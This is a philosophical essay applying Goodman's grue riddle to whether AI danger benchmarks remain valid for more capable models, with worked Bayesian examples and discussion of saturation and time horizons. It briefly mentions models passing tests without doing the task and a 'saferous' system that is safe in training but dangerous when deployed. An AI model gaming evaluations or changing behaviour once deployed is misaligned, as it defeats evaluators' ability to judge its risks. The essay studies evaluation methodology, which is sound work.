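# Does a benchmark's validity carry over to more capable AI systems? Goodman's new riddle of induction applied to AI evaluation

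## Benchmarks, danger thresholds and Goodman's riddle

Before OpenAI releases a new AI model, it tests it automatically for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The company sets a threshold for each test in advance. If a model scores below the threshold on the network tests, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action.

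The company has seen how the model does on a set of exercises, and from that it draws a conclusion about what the model could do for a determined attacker. Any evidence linking the two comes from existing models, while the decision usually concerns a model stronger than all of them. Expecting a link that held for weaker models to hold for stronger ones is an induction, a step from observed cases to unobserved ones. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) sharpened the question of when such a step is justified, using an invented colour word, "grue".

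### Scores, criteria and validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A common form in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver exploits a deliberately weakened program to read a hidden string of text, the flag. According to OpenAI figures reported in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

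Retrieving flags harms nobody, but developers care about it as a sign of something else, the criterion, such as success in a full simulated attack on a company's network or, in biology, success in hands-on laboratory work. They could observe the criterion more directly, but that would be more expensive.

In biology, an easier test and a harder one gave different impressions of how much AI models help non-experts. Carter Musheno's overview for the think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model (one of the most capable then available) had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did practical work in a wet laboratory, and access to mid-2025 models made no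 significant difference to whether they completed the sequence of steps. A trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But anyone who had seen only the protocol results would probably have expected the models to help more in the laboratory.

The concept of validity comes from educational and psychological testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score, so a test by itself is neither valid nor invalid. Michael Kane later turned this into a procedure in which evaluators write out the chain of inferences from the score to the decision, then look for evidence for each link.

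On this view, the 76% above can be good evidence that the newer model solves more exercises of that kind than GPT-5 does. It is much weaker evidence that the newer model could not get into a well-defended bank, because failing a quarter of the exercises does not show whether the model would also fail against a bank.

### Policy thresholds, and the two inferences that lead to them

A policy threshold is a capability level at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, with tools and without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day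 exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal by its user.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's 2025 rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

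These definitions describe what a model can do in the world, without reference to benchmark scores. Their wording also changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a post from the end of 2025, counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants, which seems easier than automating an attack from end to end. A low benchmark score might be decent evidence that a model can't do the harder task but weak evidence that it can't do the easier one.

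Developers use two kinds of inference to judge from a model's score whether it has reached a danger threshold. In a rule-out inference, they conclude from a low score that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and in a rule-in inference, they conclude from a high score that it has one. OpenAI's decisions of 2026 include an example of each, though the company also weighed expert assessments and other evidence. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, which ruled out Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary results for the next model, Astra, were strong enough that the company could not rule Critical out. The company was admitting that it could no longer make the rule-out inference, which is weaker than ruling Critical in. It ruled Critical in on 1 September, after further evaluations, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra*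 designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

Ruling out a capability is harder to justify than establishing that it is present. OpenAI regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for eliciting abilities from existing models. A lower bound can show that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, the developer must also assume that the true level is not far above the measured one. Experience with earlier models is the natural support for that assumption. OpenAI therefore hedges, saying that the panel "may" conclude that the capability is missing. The panel also considers other evidence and can order what the company calls deep dives, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies, to check the automated results.

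Much still depends on the automated results. OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can measure capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". That is a claim about validity, and OpenAI means it to hold for models that do not exist yet.

### Policy thresholds and break points

The claim could be true of every model up to some level of capability and false of models above it. The benchmark's break point is the capability level, if there is one, above which the benchmark stops tracking its criterion.

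The break point and the policy threshold are both levels on the same scale, but they have no inherent connection. People set a policy threshold and can move it by editing a document. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Such a rewrite can move the High or Critical threshold, but it doesn't move any break point. A break point is a fact about a test and the systems that take it, and a developer may not know where it is or whether it exists.

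A benchmark's usefulness for a decision depends on whether it stops tracking capability before or after the policy threshold. A cyber benchmark might track real attacking skill only up to the level of a competent professional. If the threshold is below that level, the scores can still inform decisions there. If it is above, a model can approach and cross the threshold while its score no longer tracks its skill. The same benchmark might therefore work well for the High threshold but be useless for the Critical one.

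### The old problem of induction

Goodman set out his riddle in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture that became the third chapter of his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He began with a problem David Hume had raised in the eighteenth century, which was why we should make one prediction rather than another. A prediction does not report an observation, and it does not follow logically from past observations, because what has happened sets no logical limit on what will happen. Hume answered that predictions come from habit. When one kind of event has often been followed by another, we come to expect the second after the first.

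Many philosophers complained that Hume had explained where predictions come from but not what justifies them. Goodman defended Hume. He argued that nobody can know in advance that a prediction will come true, so asking for a way to tell true predictions from false ones beforehand is asking for foreknowledge. He compared induction with deduction, where logicians drop a rule if it allows inferences they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. The agreement these adjustments produce is the only justification for either the rules or the inferences. The remaining task for induction is therefore to state its rules, which means saying what separates valid predictions from invalid ones.

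Goodman used two examples to show that whether an instance supports a generalisation depends on more than the form of the argument. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, it is more credible that other pieces do, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, it is no more credible that the other men there are too. Both arguments have the form "this A is B, so all As are B". Goodman called generalisations like the one about copper lawlike and those like the one about third sons accidental. He called a regularity projectible if its observed instances justify expecting it in unobserved cases.

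### Emeralds, green and grue

So far this might look like a matter of weeding out a few silly examples. The emeralds show that it is worse than that.

Suppose that all the emeralds anyone has examined before a certain time *t* are green. Goodman introduces the predicate "grue", which applies to all things examined before *t* just in case they are green, and to other things just in case they are blue. Write E(*x*) for "someone examines *x* before *t*". The definition, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, then comes to this:

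Grue(*x*) if and only if (E(*x*) and Green(*x*)) or (not-E(*x*) and Blue(*x*)).

A thing is grue if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. People often misremember this as being green until *t* and turning blue afterwards. Timothy Chow, who has collected Goodman's wordings, quotes a later remark in which Goodman calls this a common misunderstanding and says that a thing need not change colour to remain grue. An emerald that is examined before *t* and stays green for ever is grue for ever. So is a stone that has always been blue and is first examined after *t*.

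At *t*, every emerald that a gemmologist has examined and found to be green is also grue. If instances support generalisations, the gemmologist's evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first generalisation implies that every unexamined emerald is green, while the second implies that it is blue.

Goodman extends the problem beyond emeralds in a footnote, where he defines an "emerose" as an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so by the same rule roses examined after *t* will be blue. With a suitable choice of predicate, the gemmologist's observations support any prediction about anything. Everyone is sure that the green prediction is the right one, and the riddle is to explain what makes it right, given that the observations do not.

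One reply is that people rely on background knowledge. They know that samples of one material usually agree in conductivity and that men in a lecture audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Goodman accepts this but asks how such knowledge carries over from one case to another. Evidence that all iron conducts electricity makes "all zirconium conducts electricity" a better candidate for support, but not "all the objects on my desk conduct electricity". Iron and zirconium both fall under the wider generalisation that every class of things of the same material is uniform in conductivity, which seems to explain the difference. But iron and the objects on the desk also fall under a wider generalisation, that every class of things either of the same material or on a desk is uniform in conductivity. Preferring the first generalisation means treating it as lawlike and the second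 as accidental, which is the distinction the reply was meant to explain.

### Why "grue mentions a time" is no answer

Most people first think grue is a trick, because its definition refers to a particular time, whereas "green" just names a colour. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, similarly proposed in 1947 that projectible predicates are the purely qualitative ones, whose meaning involves no particular time or place.

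Goodman's answer uses a second invented predicate, "bleen". Something is bleen if it is examined before *t* and is blue, or is not examined before *t* and is green. The four predicates are related as follows.

| Predicate | Colour if examined before *t* | Colour if not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Green | green | green |
| Blue | blue | blue |
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |

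Imagine a language in which "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words. Its speakers have no simple word for green, but they can define one:

Green(*x*) if and only if (E(*x*) and Grue(*x*)) or (not-E(*x*) and Bleen(*x*)).

In that language, the definition of "green" mentions a time. The definition is correct, as the table shows, and has the same structure as the English definition of "grue". So whether a predicate refers to a time depends on which words one starts with, and a speaker of the other language could make Carnap's complaint about "green" with equal justification. Banning every hypothesis that is equivalent to one mentioning a particular place or time would also rule out too much, because "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

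Goodman did not conclude that people should take grue seriously as a forecast about emeralds. He agreed that "green" is well behaved and "grue" is not, and he conceded that scientists get along perfectly well without meeting such predicates. His point was that neither the form of a generalisation nor a supposed purity in its meaning accounts for the difference. (His own later proposal turned on entrenchment, roughly how often people have projected a predicate in the past.)

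### The riddle for benchmarks

Goodman's argument does not require the dividing line to be a date. He says himself that predicting the future from the past is a narrower version of the general problem of projecting from any given set of cases to others. We can replace emeralds with AI models, and *t* with a level of capability above any that evaluators have yet been able to check. Each model whose benchmark score has been found to agree with the criterion is equally an instance of "this benchmark tracks dangerous capability at every level" and of "this benchmark tracks dangerous capability up to that level and not beyond it". The second sentence sounds contrived because it mentions a particular level, but Goodman's bleen example shows that this is not enough to dismiss it.

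Benchmarks pose a harder problem than Goodman's emeralds. Everyone agrees that emeralds examined after *t* will be green, and the only puzzle is why that prediction is justified. With benchmarks, the prediction itself is in doubt, because a test that works for weak candidates can fail for strong ones, as anyone who has set examinations knows. When a developer relies on a low score to rule out a danger in a model stronger than any before it, it is therefore an open question whether "tracks dangerous capability" is a predicate like "green" or one like "grue".

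## Two hypotheses that fit every model tested so far

We can state the disagreement exactly by writing both hypotheses as claims about a probability. Let *c* be a model's capability level, *S* its benchmark score, and *D* the event that the model meets the criterion, for example by completing a full simulated attack on a network. The level *c* has to come from something other than the benchmark, such as the amount of computation used to train the model. Suppose evaluators have checked several models against the criterion and found that a model with score *s* meets it with probability *f*(*s*), which is small for low scores and large for high ones.

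The constant-validity hypothesis extends this relation to every capability level in question. With the vertical bar read as "given", it comes to this:

P(*D* | *S* = *s*, *c*) = *f*(*s*) for every level *c*.

The break hypothesis extends the relation only as far as a break point *b*:

P(*D* | *S* = *s*, *c*) = *f*(*s*) for levels up to *b*, and *g*(*s*) for levels above *b*, where *g* differs from *f*.

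Above the break point, the score may be uninformative, or it may be informative but mean something different than it does below that point. A rule-out inference is dangerous when *g* is larger than *f* at low scores, because a model could then do badly on the benchmark and still carry out the attack.

Now suppose that every model anyone has checked lies below *b*. By Bayes's theorem, the odds between two hypotheses after some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If a model with score *s* met the criterion, both hypotheses give that result a probability of *f*(*s*). If it did not, both give 1 − *f*(*s*). (The hypotheses don't differ over which scores to expect, only over what the scores indicate.) Each model contributes a ratio of 1, and so does any number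 of models together:

P(data | constant validity) / P(data | break at *b*) = 1.

Evaluators who initially think constant validity is twenty times as probable as a break at *b* should still think it exactly twenty times as probable after checking ten models or a thousand.

The same holds for emeralds, as the philosopher Elliott Sober shows in *No Model, No Inference*. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that the emeralds examined so far are green, so each gives the observations a probability of 1. The observations make both generalisations more probable, but they raise the probability of "all emeralds are green" by more only if it was already the more probable of the two.

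### Twelve levels without a failure

It does not follow that a good record is worthless, because a record can eliminate the breaks that would already have happened.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator divides the capability scale into twenty levels. A break "at level 13" means that the old relation first fails at that level. The evaluator gives constant validity a probability of 0.5 and a break at each of the twenty levels a probability of 0.025. Evaluators then check models at levels 1 to 12 and find that validity holds every time. If their checks are good enough to catch any failure, this rules out twelve of the possible breaks, which had a total probability of 0.3. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.7 raises constant validity from 0.5 to about 0.71 and a break at level 13 from 0.025 to about 0.036, so constant validity is still twenty times as probable as a break at level 13.

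The evaluator's probability that the benchmark still works for the next model, at level 13, is now about 0.96, up from 0.675 before the checks. It falls to 0.86 at level 16 and 0.71 at level 20.

Now suppose a second evaluator also starts with 0.5 on constant validity, but puts all of the other 0.5 on a break at level 13. The reason might be that human experts wrote the tasks and judged the answers, so the benchmark is likely to fail, if it fails at all, once models pass expert level, which is level 13. The twelve successes rule out neither hypothesis, so both stay at 0.5.

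To apply this to a decision, suppose that a low-scoring model meets the criterion 2% of the time while the benchmark works and 50% of the time once it has failed. The table shows the result for each evaluator and adds a third case, in which the evaluator spreads the risk equally but the checks miss half of all failures. This third case is probably closer to real practice, since observing the criterion takes a lot of resources and evaluators do it for few models.

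| How the evaluator treats the risk of a break | Constant validity after twelve successes | Benchmark works at level 13 | A low scorer at level 13 meets the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads it equally over levels 1–20 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 3.7% |
| Spreads it equally, with checks that miss half of failures | 0.69 | 0.93 | 5.3% |
| Puts it all on level 13 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 26% |

A developer might accept a 4% risk and refuse a 26% risk, and the same test results are compatible with both.

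### The evidence needs a model of how breaks arise

The evaluators who spread the risk and those who concentrate it have the same data and started with the same confidence in constant validity. They disagree because they make different assumptions about how a benchmark comes to fail. Similarly, Sober argues that past observations alone never favour green over grue, so anyone who favours green must be assuming something more about the world. Statisticians call a set of such assumptions a model, hence his title.

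He also shows that evidence can make a generalisation more probable without making its next case more probable. Suppose someone draws two balls, each with an independent and even chance of being red or green. The probability that both are green rises from 0.25 to 0.5 once the first turns out green, but the probability that the second is green stays at 0.5. The same could be true of benchmarks. If each new generation of models differed so much from the last that the benchmark had an independent and even chance of being valid for it, twelve successes would raise the probability of validity at all twenty levels from about one in a million to one in 256. The probability of validity at level 13 would still be one half.

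Past cases support the next one only if they are positively correlated with it, which requires some process that links them. For emeralds, Sober suggests a shared microstructure that determines their colour. The corresponding claim for a cyber benchmark might be that the exercises and real attacks require the same skills, and that this is as true of strong models as of weak ones. The twelve earlier successes support the next one if this claim or another like it is true, but not otherwise.

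Sober would object to the numbers above. He doubts that a generalisation has an objective prior probability unless it describes the outcome of a chance process, and he thinks a merely personal prior has no bearing on what the evidence supports. The 0.5s are stipulations, and nobody should defend a release decision with them. But evaluators can test the accounts of failure behind the numbers, because those are claims about the world.

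This also answers the worry that a pessimist could use the argument to dismiss any record, however long. If an evaluator puts the whole risk of a break on level 13 and validity holds there, that evaluator must raise the probability that validity is constant from 0.5 to 1. An evaluator who spread the risk across levels raises it only from 0.71 to 0.74. A pessimist who then moves the break to level 14 needs a new reason for doing so. So if there is a good causal reason to expect a break at some level, a check at that level is far more informative than another check below it.

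### Grue, quus and the stretched spring

The analogy with emeralds is imperfect in a way that makes break hypotheses more credible than grue. Whether an emerald is grue depends partly on when someone first examines it, and nobody can think of how that date would affect the stone's colour. A break hypothesis depends instead on capability, which is a property of the model itself and could easily affect how it does on a test. The next model will have more of this capability than any past model had.

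That makes the problem closer to ordinary extrapolation. Suppose an engineer hangs weights of up to twelve kilograms from a spring and finds that it stretches in proportion to the load. The results fit both "the stretch is always proportional to the load" and "the stretch is proportional to the load up to some limit". The engineer has not observed a limit, but would take the second hypothesis seriously because every real spring has one. Philosophers knew about the general problem long before Goodman. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, quotes W. Stanley Jevons, who warned in 1874 that a pattern can hold without exception for a long run and then fail without notice.

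*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies a variant of "grue" to AI safety. It takes any condition that holds throughout a system's training but stops holding in use, and defines "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. A developer who trained the system on safe responses also trained it on saferous ones. How worrying this is depends on the condition. If the condition is only that the calendar shows a certain year, "saferous" is no more credible than "grue". If it is that the system has never had access to anybody's bank account, it is easy to see how gaining access might change the system's behavior.

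Philosophy has a closer match for the break hypothesis in an example of Saul Kripke's from 1982, which Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, sets beside Goodman's riddle. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

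*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus, so if you meant quus, you should have answered 5. As with the break hypothesis, the dividing line is a threshold in a quantity, and all the past cases were too small to reach it.

You might reply that you had a rule in mind, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic answers that you have only counted small heaps, so by "count" you may have meant "quount", which differs from counting when one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more. Evaluators can run into the same difficulty if they explain a benchmark's good record by saying that the exercises and real attacks require the same skills, because the evidence for this also comes from weaker models.

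Dorst argues that Goodman's riddle, as Goodman understood it, is a special case of Kripke's paradox. The benchmark problem only partly resembles that paradox, in which a sceptic claims that no fact about you settles which function you meant. Whether a benchmark works at level 13 is a matter of fact, and evaluators can find out by testing a model at that level against the criterion. If they have an explanation in terms of skills, they can also study what the exercises and the attacks require, without waiting for a stronger model.

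### Does the symmetry of grue and green matter here?

To the complaint that the definition of "grue" mentions a time, Goodman replied that the definition of "green" does too if we start from "grue" and "bleen". A speaker whose language starts from those words can say anything in favour of "grue" that an English speaker can say in favour of "green". Norton thinks this symmetry is the only new thing in the riddle, and that it defeats itself.

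In the first case he considers, the symmetry extends to every relevant fact, so a complete science written in terms of grue matches ours sentence by sentence. The two sciences then very probably describe the same world in different words, like a length given in inches and in centimetres. An account of induction that gives no reason to prefer one has not failed, because there is nothing to choose between them. In the second case, some further fact fits only one description, and we may use that fact in an account of induction.

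Norton imagines emeralds carved as left or right hands. An emerald is "reft-handed" if it is examined before *t* and right-handed, or not examined before *t* and left-handed. Take a glove that fits a reft-handed emerald from before *t* and try it on a reft-handed emerald first examined afterwards. It will not fit, so the glove breaks the symmetry. For the colour of real emeralds, the fact that does the work is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties. (On Norton's wider view, the "material theory of induction", local facts of this kind are what warrant every induction.)

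Benchmarks clearly belong to the case in which further facts break the symmetry. If a model at level 13 scores badly and then breaks into the simulated network, that is a difference in what happens, whatever vocabulary we use. Norton's argument therefore gives us good reason to think that Goodman's symmetry does not rule out evidence favouring constant validity over a break. But his argument does not supply the fact that would favour constant validity. Nobody knows that tests of one type stay valid for stronger candidates in the way that chemists know that gems of one type share their colour.

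A weaker version of Goodman's point still applies to the choice of a capability scale. Suppose each of the twenty levels in the example is a doubling of training compute, the amount of computation used in training. Spreading the risk equally over the levels gave constant validity a probability of 0.71 after twelve successes. Another evaluator might spread it equally over compute itself, which sounds just as neutral. But each doubling adds as much compute as everything before it, so the first twelve levels cover only about 0.4% of the range. Twelve successes then rule out almost none of the possible points of failure, and the probability of constant validity rises only from 0.5 to 0.501.

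Levels and amounts of compute are just two ways of labelling the same models, so Norton would rightly say that no fact about the models makes either labelling the true one. Spreading the risk equally is therefore not a neutral starting point on either scale. An evaluator who spreads it equally over doublings needs a reason to assume that a break is as likely between one thousand and two thousand units of compute as between one million and two million.

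Even the observed relation can look different on another scale. Release dates order models differently from compute, because a small new model may have used less compute than a large old one. If a benchmark fails for every model above a certain amount of compute, a plot by release date would show it working for some new models and failing for others, which an evaluator might mistake for noise.

A third option is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. This works well as a scale if the scores rise and fall together. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites a preliminary analysis by Krakauer of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024. The share fell to 64% when models that do extra reasoning before they answer arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four benchmarks are too few to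 establish a second dimension. If the result holds up, "more capable" became less well defined after those models arrived, which makes it less clear what it means to claim that validity stays constant as models become more capable.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. This seems to favor the constant-validity hypothesis, which has no break point or second function *g*.

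The standard objection is that simplicity depends on language. A single new word for "tracks the criterion up to level 12 and departs from it in manner *g* above that" would make the break hypothesis very short. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that this trick works for any theory. If the symbol Ξ stands for everything the theory asserts, suitably combined, the theory can be written as Ξ = 0. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, has the same problem, because that length depends on the programming language.

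To avoid this, Scorzato restricts which rewritings count. He requires each theory to include a list of the quantities treated as directly measurable, with the precision of each. He adds that a single direct measurement always gives a range of values without gaps, so a thermometer reading can be 20 ± 1 degrees but not "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and allow the same measurements with the same precision. A theory's "epistemic complexity" is then the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation.

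This does separate green from grue. Suppose a gemmologist first examines an emerald at almost exactly time *t*, with a slightly inaccurate clock. In English the result is "green, at about *t*". In the other language it is "either grue or bleen", with a gap between the two, so the gemmologist did not measure grue directly. In reply to the objection that somebody could build a grue detector, Scorzato argues that a detector whose readings had no gaps would either be less accurate than a colour meter with a clock or have to respond to a new physical quantity. In the second case, the theory would have to include that quantity among its assumptions, which would make it longer.

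The proposal helps less with benchmarks, because a break hypothesis doesn't need artificial words. Evaluators can measure scores, compute and success against the criterion directly, and the hypothesis is longer than constant validity only by a break point and an account of what happens above it. Scorzato's rule is to discard the more complex of two equally accurate theories, provided the difference in complexity is larger than the uncertainty in estimating it. Applied to the benchmark alone, this rule would probably favour constant validity.

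Few people would consider the benchmark by itself, though. On Scorzato's account, a theory has an advantage if it shares assumptions with other theories that scientists need anyway. The engineer's theory of metals already implies that springs have limits, so a spring without one would require an extra assumption. Similarly, if a general theory of testing implied that tests fail for candidates stronger than the test writers, a benchmark that never failed would be the more complicated hypothesis. Which hypothesis is simpler therefore still depends on what is known about how benchmarks fail.

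Scorzato also does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to make true predictions. He thinks that asking them to be brings back Hume's problem, and he aims only to describe the choices on which scientists broadly agree. Dorst distinguishes describing which inductions people accept from justifying them. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the justification, and there is no settled agreement about benchmarks to describe. Sober says more bluntly that simplicity is never in itself a reason to believe a hypothesis, and that once someone states the facts that make the simpler hypothesis more probable, there is no need to mention its simplicity. This seems right for benchmarks. It is fair to test constant validity before more elaborate hypotheses because it is simpler, but that is not a good reason to rely on it when a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous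 model.

### One inference at a time

The rival hypotheses so far have differed over a level on a scale, but hypotheses that fit the same results can also differ over what the successful models succeeded at. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, describes Goodman's problem as choosing among the indefinitely many patterns in past observations, since they can't all continue. He holds that the odd predicate is not the trouble with the grue induction. Reynolds finds the same choice among ordinary predicates.

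His example is a legal benchmark that gives a model some documents and asks questions about them. If the model does well, we could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions about a supplied text, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every question on the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law in a live database, compare authorities and write a memo with citations. Adding more questions of the same kind may not help to decide between them, just as examining more emeralds before *t* does not help to decide between green and grue.

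Testing a model in more subjects is not enough either. Reynolds considers a model that passes tasks in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning. It may have a general capability, or its success may depend on features the tasks share, such as a familiar format, short duration, overlap with the training data, or no need to use tools. To find out which, an evaluator has to vary those features or test the model on the target tasks directly.

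For this reason Reynolds defines projectibility more narrowly than Goodman did. In his usage it belongs to one bounded inference, from these results to those unobserved cases under stated conditions, and never to a benchmark as such. One result can strongly support a prediction about further questions of the same type and barely support a prediction about professional work. He also refuses to sum this up in a single projectibility score, because a claim may be well supported for one use, refuted for another and simply untested for a third. (He builds a procedure for auditing chains of such inferences on this definition.)

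The definition fits the worked example, where twelve successes gave a 0.96 probability that the benchmark works one level up but only 0.71 that it works eight levels up. If the High threshold for cybersecurity is just above the strongest model checked so far and the Critical threshold is far above it, a developer could be justified in relying on a low score at High but not at Critical. If we asked only whether the benchmark "is projectible", we would miss this difference.

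Reynolds writes about success, but a rule-out inference starts from failure, which can also be described too broadly. Suppose a model retrieves few flags in a set of hacking exercises. We might say it can't attack computer networks. We might also say it can't do so with the tools the evaluators provided, or within the time they allowed, or when the flaw is of a kind a human designer thought to plant. For weak models these descriptions may all be true, because a model that can't exploit a planted flaw with the standard tools can't do much else either. A stronger model might run out of time on the exercises but succeed against a real network over several days.

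A narrower description like this also gives a reason why the benchmark might stop working, unlike the hypothesis "the benchmark works up to level 12". If lack of time holds the model back, the benchmark should start to mislead at the level where models can make good use of more time than the exercises allow. Evaluators can look for that level by extending the time limit and seeing which models improve. If none do, they have some evidence that the benchmark doesn't fail in this way for the models they tested, but not yet for stronger models.

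## Ceilings, faulty questions and cheating at the top of the scale

The time-limit case is hypothetical, but by 2026 evaluators had documented several other ways a score becomes less informative as models improve. A model may get almost every question right, so its score can hardly rise. Most of its remaining failures may come from mistakes in the questions. Or the model may find a way to pass without doing the task.

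### Ceilings

Psychologists relate ability to test results with item response theory, which gives the probability that someone of ability θ answers a question (an "item") correctly. A common version of the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and *a* is how sharply the question separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it. Someone whose ability equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

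On a test of 200 questions, all with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a model's expected score rises from 18% to 82% as its ability rises from −1 to 1. The same increase in ability from 3 to 5 raises the expected score only from 98.9% to 99.9%. That gain of about one percentage point is close to the test's sampling error, which is about 0.7 points at ability 3. A model of ability 3 has about a one in nine chance of getting a perfect score.

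| Ability | Expected score | Expected wrong answers out of 200 | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 36 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.1 | about 2 |

(The last column is 1/√(200*a*²P(1 − P)), an approximation that is rough at ability 5.)

A ceiling like this is a true break point. If a full simulated attack on a network behaves like a single question with *a* = 1.5 and a difficulty of 4, a model of ability 3 completes it 18% of the time and a model of ability 5 completes it 82% of the time, although both score around 99% on the benchmark. The same score therefore means different things for models of different ability, which is the break hypothesis.

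Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable, and stagnated if the scores are indistinguishable but there is still room above them. For 60 text benchmarks, chosen mostly from developers' technical reports, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error. They used this ratio, *R*, to calculate an index, exp(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high or very high saturation, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

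The figure of 29 depends on debatable choices. To keep large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root when they estimate the noise. Suppose the best model gets 90% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth gets 85%. By the ordinary formula, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference. With 20 questions in place of 400, the gap is only 0.5 standard errors and the index is 0.79, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. The index also doesn't separate saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, the index would also be high if the five best models were all stuck at 30%. So 29 is roughly the number of benchmarks that rank the leading models poorly, and fewer than that may have run out of difficult questions.

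### A time horizon with no upper end

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a measure that seems less likely to hit a ceiling. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR (2026) fits the following curve to a model's results on a set of mostly software tasks:

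P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of the task length *t* in place of difficulty, the logarithm of the horizon *h* in place of ability, and β in place of *a*. Unlike a percentage, the horizon has no maximum, but the supply of tasks is limited.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that reached up to about 60. The upper limit was five times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set would take a human eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and for 26 of those METR estimated the time instead of measuring it. No task is longer than 30 hours, so hardly any data constrain the upper part of the curve.

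One of METR's checks shows how odd the results can become. METR took the data for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This is strictly better performance, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The reason is that a few failures on easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve takes longer to come down to 50%. METR also found that the horizon falls to about 7 hours if it leaves out the tasks that are publicly available. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which the model did very well explain the drop.)

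In May 2026, METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The warning and the confidence intervals both show that the measure is close to its limit.

### Sixteen members of staff

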